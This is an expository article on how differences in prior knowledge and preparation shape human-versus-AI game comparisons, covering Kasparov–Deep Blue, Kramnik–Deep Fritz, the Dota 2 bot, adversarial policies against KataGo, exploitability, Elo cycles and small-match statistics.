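# Information asymmetry in comparisons of human and AI performance

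## What a human-versus-AI comparison claims and what each side can know

Researchers and companies have long measured AI systems against people, first at board games, later at video games, and now in exams and professional tasks. The result depends on each side's skill and on what it knew beforehand, which depends on whether it could study the other side, how long it had prepared, and whether the conditions were familiar. An information asymmetry is a difference in what the two sides know about each other, the task or the conditions that is large enough to affect the result.

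A chess champion might play a match against a program for the first time, then play another after a month of practice against it. The program is the same and the champion's general strength has barely changed, but the champion now knows which positions the program misplays and can steer towards them. The two matches may well end differently, and a newspaper could report either one as the result of human against machine.

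Something like this happened on a small scale in early 2026. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs bots on the website Lichess that begin the game with pieces missing. Several people built them from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, separately from its regular project. One bot starts without its queen, against an opponent who starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that this bot won over 86% of the points in its first 300 games against strong titled players, and that Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a losing record on the first day but finished ahead, 20 to 14, and won the prize. Xiong credited many earlier one-minute games against a related bot that starts without its queen while its opponent has all their pieces. Xiong was also the strongest player to try, so practice cannot be the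 whole explanation, but strength alone does not explain the improvement after the first day.

### The two sides

In a human-versus-AI comparison, the human side includes the contestant and everyone who prepares them, and the machine side includes the program, its developers, their advisers and its training data.

In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, played eight games in Bahrain against the program Deep Fritz. His team included two grandmasters who had helped him prepare, as Kohlmeyer recalls in *20 years ago* (2022). One of his assistants received a copy of the program in August 2001, when the match was still due that autumn, according to the organisers' answers to critics, which Laight (2001) copied to a chess forum in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*. ChessBase, the program's publisher, says Kramnik spent a week practising against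 it. ChessBase also had to freeze the code several months before the match. The Chessprogramming wiki describes this as a concession after 1997, when Garry Kasparov had to play IBM's Deep Blue, an almost unknown opponent.

A frozen program is one that its developers may not change after a stated date. The freeze in Bahrain was incomplete, because the published rules let the Fritz team switch to other prepared openings between games and add up to ten ply (a ply is one move by one player) of new opening analysis. Kramnik led 3–1 at half-time, and the Fritz developer Frans Morsch complained that the program kept reaching exactly the positions Kramnik wanted. The match ended 4–4. Kohlmeyer attributes Fritz's recovery partly to the team's adjustments and partly to Kramnik's fatigue, but no one can tell from the games alone how much each contributed.

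If developers don't freeze an AI system during a comparison, human players may face a different version from one day to the next. In August 2017, OpenAI brought a bot for one-against-one play in the video game Dota 2 to the game's main annual tournament. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a professional, Pajkatt, beat the bot in a game on Monday by buying an unusual item early, and the developers added that item to the list the bot trained with. On Wednesday, the new version beat a top player, Arteezy, 10–0. On Thursday, after more training, the bot beat Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, 6–0. Sumail then played Wednesday's version and won 2–1. The extra day of training may explain the difference, or Sumail may have learned from the six losses, and these games aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

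### Knowledge, preparation and familiarity

Knowledge of the opponent is the most obvious kind of asymmetry. A professional's career may be on public record, so the machine side can search it for openings the player handles badly, while a new program may have no published games at all. The human can also have the advantage. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Stratego is a board game in which the players hide the identity of their pieces. The researchers told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, and spread twenty games over three weeks so that he could plan between games. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, called this a large handicap for the machine. Ataraxos still won, with 15 wins, 4 draws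 and 1 loss.

A frozen program can't correct a weakness, because it plays the same way after a loss as before. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) could run the Go program KataGo as often as they liked, and they trained a second program purely to beat it. The second program loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings stronger than any human player.

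The machine side can usually prepare far more than the human side, and the two also prepare differently. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a browser strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors, with a simulator that can run over 40 million game turns a second on one of them. People play two turns a second. But almost all of the agent's practice was general, against itself, whereas Kramnik spent his week with Fritz preparing for that one opponent. Human players also learn from other people's work. Someone who takes up chess can study centuries of published analysis. Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to, had about 19,000 active players on the main site in 2025, and its best player has had much less to study. In an exam, the same asymmetry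 appears as contamination, which means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data.

The last kind is familiarity with the conditions, such as the rules, time limit, interface and setting. People do worse in an unfamiliar format. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, avoided this problem when they tested Obscuro, their program for Fog of War chess. They chose three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, the most popular time limit on that site. Straka and colleagues likewise ran their agent through the public version of the game at its normal pace. For a program, unfamiliar conditions are situations that its training never produced. OpenAI let visitors at the 2017 tournament try to beat the Dota 2 bot by any means, and in over 1,000 games they found three reliable ways to win. One was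 to lure the computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell, which no sensible opponent would do in an ordinary game.

### Three readings of "superhuman"

A claim that a system is superhuman can mean that it beats the usual competitors, the best people when they are unprepared, or the best people when they are prepared. A prepared opponent has had the chance to study the program's past games or play against it before the games that count, and time to use what they learned.

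Much of the published evidence supports only the weaker readings. Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against players of mixed strength, which shows how it performs against those players as a group. Zhang and Sandholm then invited the top-ranked player to a twenty-game match over two days. Obscuro won 16–4, and they concluded that it was superhuman. The player had one night to analyse the first ten games. The reported p-value of 0.0118 is good evidence that the win was not luck, but it does not show how the same player would have scored after a month of analysis.

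The agent of Straka and colleagues comes closer to the strongest reading. The same version stayed on the game's public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings, and anyone could watch its recorded games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community regards as the best ever, a long enough series for that player to learn its habits. But nobody had organised or paid the ladder's players to look for a weakness, and nobody could run a private copy of the agent during those two months. Niemeijer at least had a financial reason to look for one, with a fee of $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. None of these players had the unlimited access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. Each result holds for the degree of preparation that its test allowed.

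KataGo is the clearest case of a program that is superhuman on the first two readings but not on the third. OpenAI's post on the Dota 2 bot calls the system superhuman and, on the same page, lists the ways in which visitors beat it. Both statements are correct. Headlines rarely make clear which reading is meant, and readers of research papers often have to work it out from the match conditions. Straka and colleagues are an exception, because they list the four records that define what they mean by calling their agent superhuman.

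### Ratings, self-play, search and elicitation

Many claims of superhuman play rest on an Elo rating, a number that predicts scores from past results. The expected score P is the average number of points per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. For a player rated D points above the opponent, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* approximates it as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, for the stronger player and 0.24 for the weaker. These values match the official table of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023). The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap, so Obscuro's 80% against the top player corresponds to a lead of 241 points.

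After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (score − expected score). FIDE sets K at 10 for established players who have reached 2,400, so one of them gains 7.6 points for beating someone rated 200 points higher. A player who has just discovered a reliable trick against one program will rise slowly, and the rating will not show where the points came from.

The formula also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A's expected score against B is above ½, A's rating must be higher than B's, so each player in the cycle would need a higher rating than the next, which is impossible. Go now has such a cycle, in which the program of Wang and colleagues beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the program of Wang and colleagues. A rating list can be accurate about average results without showing the cycle. Exploitability measures weaknesses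 like KataGo's. It is how much a fixed strategy loses, compared with perfect play, to the strategy that scores highest against it.

Many of these programs learned by self-play, in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). In the simplest form, one network plays both sides, the game's result is the only reward, and training shifts the network towards the moves that led to wins. Self-play needs no human games or opponents. In theory, an idealised version converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit. Real training stops far short of that and visits only the positions that the agent's own play leads to. This is how the Dota 2 bot could beat top professionals and still have no good answer to an early purchase it had never encountered.

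Many programs use game-tree search during play. The program tries out its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome against good replies. With hidden information, it must also guess where the opponent's pieces are. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has observed, often up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred. It then works out a strategy for both players on that sample, extends the tree, and repeats until its time is up.

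More search makes a program play better, but the gains shrink. Zhang and Sandholm found that Obscuro with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4% against a copy with half that time, but with sixteen seconds against eight it scored only 52.3%. A freeze is therefore incomplete unless it also fixes the thinking time and the hardware. The Bahrain organisers relied on the same relation when critics pointed out that Kramnik might be training on a slower computer than the one in the match. They replied that his team could give the slower machine more time per move.

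Language models taking exams often have no opponent, and much of the preparation on the machine side is elicitation, the effort to get a system's best performance after training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, several attempts with a choice of the best, and software that guides the model through a task in steps. It estimates that the gain can match that from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the amount of text a model must process to succeed grows with the time the task takes a person, so a model given a fixed allowance of text runs out first on the longest tasks.

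Generous elicitation can bias a comparison in the model's favor. If a model produces a hundred answers to an exam and submits the best one, its score is not comparable to that of a human candidate who had only one attempt.

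## How much knowing the opponent is worth, and what a short match can show

A player gains from studying an opponent only if the opponent has habits the player can exploit. Exploitability measures how much there is to gain, and for a simple game a person can calculate it by hand. The player first has to find those habits, so the gain in an actual match depends on the match's length.

### Best response and exploitability

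In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Write u(s, t) for the average winnings of a player who uses strategy s against an opponent who uses strategy t. The best response to s is the t that makes u(s, t) as small as possible. Write v for the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use a definition that amounts to

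exploitability(s) = v − min over t of u(s, t)

The result is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than v. It is zero for an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least v against every opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, where the loser of a round pays the winner 1, v is 0. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who doesn't know this and throws at random expects to break even. An opponent who knows it can throw paper every time, winning 40% of rounds and losing 30%, for an average gain of 0.10 a round. Rock would break even and scissors would lose 0.10, so paper is the best response. The program's exploitability is therefore 0.10 a round, which is the most an opponent can expect to gain by studying it.

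An observer needs a few hundred rounds to notice the program's bias toward rock. If the program were unbiased, its share of rock over n rounds would have a standard error of √(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ n). The gap between 40% and 33.3% equals two standard errors when n is 200. Even with 200 rounds, the observed share is less than two standard errors above 33.3% about half the time, and an observer needs about 410 rounds for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. Someone with the program's past games can measure the bias before the match. Over 100 rounds, that person expects to finish 10 wins ahead, with a standard deviation of about 8. Someone without the past games would see, on average, fewer than seven extra rocks in those 100 rounds, or 1.4 standard errors, and would probably not notice the bias.

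People who do get such information use only part of it. In 2007 a Facebook application called Roshambull let people play rock-paper-scissors and showed each player a sheet on the opponent's past throws. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (2019) covers more than a million of these matches. Among players with at least 100 matches, 47% reacted measurably to the sheet. At a stake of $1 a throw, these players would have won 1.49 cents on average. A best response to the predictable part of people's play would have won 14.3 cents, and an equilibrium player would have won nothing. The experienced players therefore won about a tenth of the best-response maximum, the measure used in the poker study *AlphaExploitem* (2026). One reason is that people's habits were largely reactions to their opponent's history, so to exploit them a player had to remember their own past throws, which the sheet did not show.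 Brockbank and Vul's *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* likewise found real but far from optimal exploitation when people played 300 rounds against each other.

A best response is also risky. Always throwing paper gains 0.10 a round against the biased program but loses 1 a round to anyone who switches to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026) points out more generally that a best response can be highly exploitable if the player has misjudged the opponent. A human who has found the bias in a frozen program can safely keep throwing paper.

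A program that can work out the right strategy is still exploitable if it fails to play it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave language models a variant of matching pennies, a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. The models could work out how often to choose each side but didn't choose at those rates. In the 100-game rock-paper-scissors matches of *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model that was trying to vary its moves still had biases that a strong opponent could exploit.

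### High average, high exploitability

A program's average score depends on all its opponents, while its exploitability depends only on the one that does best against it. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran 43 rock-paper-scissors programs against each other in games of 1,000 rounds. Most of the programs came from competitions in the early 2000s. PhasenBott finished an average of 232 points ahead per game, among the best scores in the field, but another program beat it by 112. A program that throws at random averaged about zero, and none of the others beat it by more than about 1.

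Beating weak opponents by a wide margin requires leaving the equilibrium. PhasenBott switches between a fixed set of tactics, using whichever is currently scoring best. This works well against predictable opponents, but a cleverer program can anticipate the switches. The best program, Greenberg, did well on both average score and worst-case loss, averaging 288 and losing by at most 4. But testing against a fixed field of opponents is a poor way to find weaknesses. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning agents against each program separately, the average worst-case loss rose from 316 to 420.

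A very strong opponent may also miss the weakness if it plays safe. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker, a toy poker game with six cards, and set it against a nearly perfect player. That player won only 30% of what a best response would have won. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives the general formula for the gain that an equilibrium player gives up to be safe against everyone. A program can therefore lose modestly to the best player in the world and still have a much larger weakness that this player never looked for.

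### Training a best response

In large games nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, because the calculation has to go through every position, and two-player no-limit poker has about 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead train an approximate best response. If the target's strategy never changes, the target can be treated as part of the environment, and training an exploiter becomes an ordinary learning problem with a reward for winning. Their exploiter searches ahead before each move and uses the target's actual strategy to sample the hidden cards the target might hold. It doesn't see the real cards, because a best response can't depend on them. Its average winnings give a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

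Researchers tested neural-network exploiters in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where the most an exploiter could win can be calculated exactly. The networks achieved between 86% and 97% of that maximum. The researchers then trained their own versions of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learns board games by self-play, and attacked those.

In Go, the exploiter learned to beat the target however much search the target used, although it took longer to find the exploit when the target searched more. It won by reaching positions where the target predicted a win and passed, while the computer's scoring rule still counted dead stones that human players would have removed. Human players would have scored these games as wins for the target, so whether the exploit shows a weakness at Go depends on the scoring rules.

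In chess, the exploiter beat a version of the target from early in training but failed against versions trained at least twice as long. This is weak evidence that the later versions were safe, because an exploiter that never wins gets no signal to learn from. Timbers and colleagues think this is why it failed. The chess program was also well below the best engines of the time.

Another difficulty arises in chess, where luck plays no part and a game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is therefore as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by how much training it takes to find the exploit. That measure matters for KataGo, which also lost to a program trained against one fixed target. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters of a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game,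 won about 1.0 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against versions with much more training. Programs that do well in competition can still be highly exploitable. According to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), programs that came second and third in that year's main computer poker competition were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

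### Cycles that a rating can't represent

Agents can beat one another in a circle even when nobody has trained an exploiter. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for the official competitive format of Pokémon and had each pair play 100 games. Among three of these agents, A beat B 83–17, B beat C 83–17, and C beat A 62–38. Their Elo ratings were 1717 for A, 1768 for B and 1573 for C, so the higher-rated agent lost in two of the three pairings.

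This follows from the Elo formula, which sets the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)), proportional to the rating difference. Around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the rating differences add up to zero, so the three logarithms must too. Here the natural logarithms add up to 1.59 + 1.59 + 0.49 ≈ 3.66. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every three players.

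The rating procedure gives no sign when the condition fails. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the system still settles on a single set of ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that those ratings correctly predict each player's total score but may be wrong about any particular pairing. The ratings also depend on who else is in the pool, so adding many copies of an opponent that a program beats will raise the program's rating.

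Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among two variants of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and a rival program called Zen. To represent this cycle, they gave each player i two more numbers, a_i and b_i, and added the term a_i b_j − b_i a_j to the rating difference between players i and j. This term changes sign when the players swap places, so it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once.

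| Win rate of the first program | Measured | Elo | Elo with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (value network) against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended formula predicts the right one each time, but it was bound to fit more closely because it has more adjustable numbers.

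How much this matters for claims about the very best players is debatable. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that a game has many cycles at middling strength and fewer towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) found that pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. If so, champions and top programs should form a fairly clean ranking. But these data come from players who want to play well in general, none of whom spent months learning to beat one particular opponent. The Pokémon results suggest that such preparation makes a large difference. As Angliss and colleagues trained their agents on more teams, the results among the agents became less cyclic. Yet when they trained an exploiter against the highest-rated agent in each of their four settings, every exploiter reached a win rate of about 100%.

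### What a handful of games can show

Suppose a program wins four games out of five against a champion. The usual exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true win rates under which such a result would not be very unlikely. At the 95% level, that range is about 28% to 99.5%. A player who wins only 28% of games in the long run will still win at least four out of five in about one match in forty, and one who wins half will do so 19% of the time.

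Draws make the calculation rougher. In a six-game chess match that ends 3½–2½, the winner's average score is 58%, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points if each game is treated as a win or a loss. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 98%, so the winner could be anywhere from 250 Elo points weaker than the loser to more than 650 points stronger. If three of the games were draws, the winner won two of the three decisive games, and a given player in an evenly matched pair would do at least that well half the time.

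Straka and colleagues report one-sided bounds that their Generals.io agent's true win rate exceeds with 95% confidence. The bounds for the other two records in this table use the same method.

| Record | Win rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Four wins in five games | 80% | 34% |
| Generals.io agent against the older program Human.exe, 13–0 | 100% | 79% |
| Obscuro against the top Fog of War chess player, 16–4 | 80% | 60% |
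| Generals.io agent against the player shimatetsu, 32–18 | 64% | 51% |
| Generals.io agent against the player Mithraaaa, 189–67 | 74% | 68% |

Programs can play far more games against each other than against people. Zhang and Sandholm used 10,000 games to show that Obscuro with one improvement scored 53.3% against a copy without it. Over 100 games, the standard error would be about five percentage points, larger than the 3.3-point gain over an even score.

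The better side also wins more often in a longer match. *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (2026) finds that a player who wins 52.5% of the points wins 80% of five-set matches. In a contest of N points between nearly equal players, each extra percentage point of skill adds about √(2N/π) percentage points to the chance of winning the match. The rule also applies to games in a series. A player who wins 55% of games wins a 5-game match about 59% of the time, a 25-game match about 69% and a 101-game match about 84%.

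All these figures assume that games are independent. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, measured how far this fails in Counter-Strike, a team shooting game in which the winners of a round can afford better weapons for the next. If any two rounds have correlation ρ, then N rounds carry only as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Parshakov estimated ρ at about 0.074, so 15 rounds were worth 7.35, and under this formula no number of rounds would be worth more than about 13.5. In a match against a program, the correlation can come from a player's form on the day or from what the player has learned. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that the games in their 20-game Stratego series were far from independent, because Pim Niemeijer was adapting throughout. They give the p-value of 0.00026 only on the assumption of independence.

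### When the weakness turns up late

The intervals also assume that the win rate stays the same throughout the match. Suppose that a player wins 10% of games against a new program, finds a weakness in game 20, and wins 90% of the games after that. In a five-game match, the player expects half a point and has less than a 1% chance of winning the match. In a 100-game match, the player expects 2 points from the first 20 games and 72 from the other 80, for a total of 74. The expected scores are level after 40 games. Two wins in 20 games give an interval of about 1% to 32%, so a 20-game match would look much more convincing than a five-game one, but it would end just before the results turn around.

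Angliss and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their agents against people. Their best agent won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. The feedback was that the agent was very strong at first but played badly in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. The five-game tests were too short to measure how many games players need to adapt.

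A short match therefore favours a side whose play is unknown to its opponent. That side can be a new program facing a champion with a published career, or a player with no public record who has practised against a program that anyone can download. A side can't gain more from being unknown than its own exploitability, so an equilibrium player would gain nothing. Niemeijer's single win against Ataraxos suggests that either the program had few weaknesses to find or 20 games were too few to find them.

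A longer match gives the human side time to learn, but a single total then mixes two different results. In the example above, the score of 74–26 doesn't reflect the human side's win rate either before it learned (one game in ten) or after (nine in ten). A test meant to measure both rates needs two phases, each with enough games to give a usable interval of its own.

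## Studying the opponent before the match: chess, shogi and Arimaa

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played two six-game matches against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2, and lost the second, in New York in May 1997, by 3½–2½. In the fifteen months between them, IBM doubled the machine's speed, improved its evaluation of positions and repaired the faults Kasparov had exposed. He therefore faced a stronger opponent in the second match, and he also knew less about it, because much of what he had learned in Philadelphia was out of date.

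### Philadelphia, 1996

Before the 1996 match in Philadelphia, Kasparov had played only Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, which he beat in two fast games in 1989. Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, quotes him calling the match a "guessing contest". He lost the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. According to Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, he then studied the program's play, found weaknesses, and used them to win three of the remaining five games and draw the other two.

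Deep Blue could not learn about Kasparov in the same way. Discover's *Deeper Blue?*, written while IBM was preparing for the rematch, lists the machine's inability to adapt to an opponent's strategy among its weaknesses. Five games are too few to say how much of Kasparov's recovery came from learning and how much from settling down after a shock. Most observers attributed it to learning and expected his advantage to grow if the two kept playing. Most experts therefore predicted he would score at least four points out of six in the rematch, a forecast that assumed he would face roughly the same opponent.

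After the match, Kasparov visited IBM's laboratory at Yorktown Heights, lectured on the games and discussed them with the Deep Blue team. He told Doggers he was sure the team had used some of his advice.

### What IBM's team prepared

About two weeks after the Philadelphia match, IBM's project manager, C. J. Tan, drew up a list of improvements. According to the New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), the list included better hardware, a better way of scoring positions, more grandmaster advisers, a way to exploit an opponent who was short of time, and a way to disguise the computer's own strategy. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, also mentions the disguise, but neither account explains what it consisted of.

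The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined the Deep Blue team full-time in August 1996. He played the machine almost every day, looking for positions it evaluated wrongly, and the programmer Joe Hoane turned his notes into code. Benjamin noticed, for example, that Deep Blue exchanged pawns too early whenever the exchange would open a file (a column of squares) for one of its rooks. A rook behind such pawns is already well placed, because the player can open the file later, at a better moment. So the programmers made Deep Blue count the rook's placement as an advantage before the exchange. In the last two months before the match, three more grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian, worked on the machine's openings.

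Most of this work would have helped against any strong player. A smaller part was aimed at Kasparov, and here the machine side had an advantage because his whole career was on public record. In their 2002 paper on Deep Blue, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, three of its developers, acknowledged that the team had prepared some material specifically for Kasparov, but wrote that none of it came up in the games.

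There is good reason to believe the developers, because Kasparov avoided his usual openings. He wanted to take the computer out of its opening book, the library of prepared moves it plays from memory, as early as possible. As Black he chose lines that he had rarely or never played. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, one commentator noticed that these lines were favourites of his old rival Anatoly Karpov. Both of his defeats came in such openings, which he had studied closely from White's side. He told the New York Times that playing against his own instincts had been a mistake. The preparation aimed at him therefore went unused, but only because he had given up the openings he knew best. The developers' reply does not address that disadvantage, or the other half of the asymmetry, which is what Kasparov could find out about Deep Blue.

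### What Kasparov had to go on

Kasparov had asked for Deep Blue's games before he signed the contract. IBM agreed, but the contract covered only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had played none since Philadelphia. Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version of the machine, toured the United States playing exhibition games, but it was a weaker program on other hardware. Kasparov told Doggers that he should have read the contract more carefully, and called his mistake "very stupid".

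Kasparov's team therefore prepared against a substitute, based partly on a general idea of how computers play and partly on commercial programs. Kasparov's essay for Time magazine, *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, describes the accepted recipe for playing against computers: avoid early fights, play slowly, wait for the machine to misjudge a position, and make no tactical errors when the fight comes. Malcolm Pein, a chess master who helped the team in New York, told Doggers that they were convinced Deep Blue took its opening moves from a commercial program called ChessGenius. Pein told them they were wrong but bought them a copy anyway.

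Kasparov's team also had the program Fritz. After the match, his computer adviser Frederic Friedel estimated that Fritz found about 80% of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so and most of the others after six to eight hours, and that it never found perhaps 1%. The few differences could still matter, because a six-game match can turn on two or three moves, and Kasparov's trouble began with one of these.

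Kasparov's approach worked in game 1, which he won. In game 2, Deep Blue had a chance to win material, but after thinking for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three, it played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with no counterplay. Schaeffer and Plaat, who both worked on game-playing programs, explained that the search had found the compensation Kasparov would get for the lost material. Kasparov did not believe that a computer could play such a move, and hinted that a person had chosen it. Yet he trusted the machine too much at the end of the same game, when he resigned in a position where he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. He told Doggers that he would have tried it against a human, but assumed that the machine could not have missed it. The line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue had searched.

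Game 6 lasted 19 moves. In a line of the Caro-Kann Defence that he had never played before, Kasparov pushed a pawn to attack a white knight. Computers of the time usually retreated, but Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn and a lasting attack on the king. Schaeffer and Plaat thought in 1997 that Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said he had believed the machine would never make this sacrifice, and that he had seen a commercial program retreat in the same position. If so, using that program as a substitute for Deep Blue misled him directly. But the sacrifice was already well known, and the line had a bad reputation among human players, so he needed no information about Deep Blue to avoid it.

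Accounts differ on how the move got into Deep Blue's book. *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009) summarises an interview in which Illescas said the team had worked on this variation on the morning of the game. Kasparov asked why anyone would choose that day to study a position he had never played. Benjamin and Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's main designer, say the move had been in the book for weeks. When Doggers asked him, Illescas deferred to Benjamin. An opening team would normally include the standard answer to a common defence, so Benjamin's version needs no special explanation. It also fits the claim that no preparation specific to Kasparov came up, because the line was not one of his.

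More troublingly, Kasparov said in the same interview that Illescas had written about IBM replacing the guard near Kasparov's rest room with a Russian speaker, who could understand Kasparov's conversations with his assistant, Yuri Dokhoian. If so, IBM could have gained information about its opponent of a kind that no match rules allow for, though nothing connects it with any particular move.

According to Kasparov, IBM's team said its software let them change Deep Blue's style during the match and its evaluation of positions from one game to the next. What he learned in game 1 might therefore no longer hold in game 2.

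Unequal study probably explains part of the result. Both of Kasparov's defeats involved a wrong belief about what the machine would do. But the machine also outplayed him for most of game 2, and he missed at least one win in game 4, an error that better information would not have prevented. He also had no rest day between games 5 and 6, which he thinks mattered a great deal.

### The dispute over the log files

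A program's log file records its calculations before each move, including the lines it examined, their scores and the time taken. After game 2 Kasparov asked to see Deep Blue's logs. Chabris (2002), in *A Match for All Seasons*, reports that the two sides agreed that IBM would print and seal them. Chabris, a psychologist and chess master, sat in the Deep Blue control room throughout the match and says that no human intervened. Kasparov wrote in his essay for Time that he still had not received the complete printouts. Noden (1997), in *Technology Tangled Up in Blue*, quotes Kasparov's demand that Deep Blue enter ordinary competitions, where other players could study it. IBM later published the logs on its website.

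An arbiter could use Deep Blue's logs to check that the program chose its own moves, and an opponent could use them to learn which positions it misjudged. IBM therefore had a competitive reason to withhold the logs from Kasparov during the match, but not from an arbiter. Because IBM was organising the event as well as playing in it, its own assurance that there was no cheating was less credible than an outsider's. A neutral expert could have read the logs in confidence and answered the cheating charge without helping Kasparov prepare.

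Kasparov then proposed a third match, of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser. He wanted the logs of ten games that Deep Blue would play beforehand against a neutral opponent. IBM declined and retired the machine, so Kasparov's promise to "tear it to pieces" was never tested, and nobody knows how Deep Blue would have done against a prepared champion. The closest evidence comes from later matches whose rules gave the human player a copy of the program. Kasparov considers those programs to have been no weaker than Deep Blue.

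### A copy for the human side

Vladimir Kramnik's match against Deep Fritz in October 2002 was the first of these. Accounts differ on when Kramnik got the program, largely because the match was postponed by a year. His assistant Miguel Illescas, who had worked on Deep Blue's openings in 1997, was sent a copy in August 2001. In the answers Laight reproduced, the organisers promised the final version for September. Both versions were meant for the match planned for that autumn. The code freeze came several months before the rescheduled match. Kramnik's team therefore had some version of Fritz for more than a year before playing, and probably a newer one for the last few months.

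The critics, writing for a website that bore Kasparov's name, asked what would stop Kramnik's team from finding hundreds of games that Fritz had lost and repeating eight of them in Bahrain. They also mentioned amateurs rated around 2100, far below master strength, who could supposedly beat any top program under such conditions. The worry is reasonable in principle, because a player can beat a program that always makes the same move in the same position by repeating one memorised win. The organisers replied that the Fritz team could choose a different prepared opening for every game, so a memorised win might work once.

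Kramnik's use of the copy was harder to block. He had learned what kind of position the program handled badly, and such positions can arise from many openings. ChessBase reports that he outplayed Fritz in simplified positions, where few pieces remain and long-term plans count for more than calculation. He won games 2 and 3 that way to lead 2½–½, and nearly won game 4. Kasparov concluded from his 1997 defeat that players need no special strategy against computers and that he should have just played great chess. But his strategy had been aimed at computers in general, whereas Kramnik's was aimed at one program that he had practised against.

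After game 4 there were two rest days. The Fritz team studied the losses and chose openings that kept the queens on the board, which makes simplification harder. Kramnik blundered in game 5 and had to resign at once. In game 6 he sacrificed a knight for an attack, and later resigned in a position that analysis the next day showed he could have defended. The last two games were short draws, and the match ended 4–4. Kramnik scored 3–1 in the first half and 1–3 in the second, against nearly the same program with different openings. This suggests that a machine's team can offset much of the advantage a human gets from access to the program before the match by changing only the opening book. The openings can't be the whole explanation, because Kramnik's two losses also included errors that he would not normally make.

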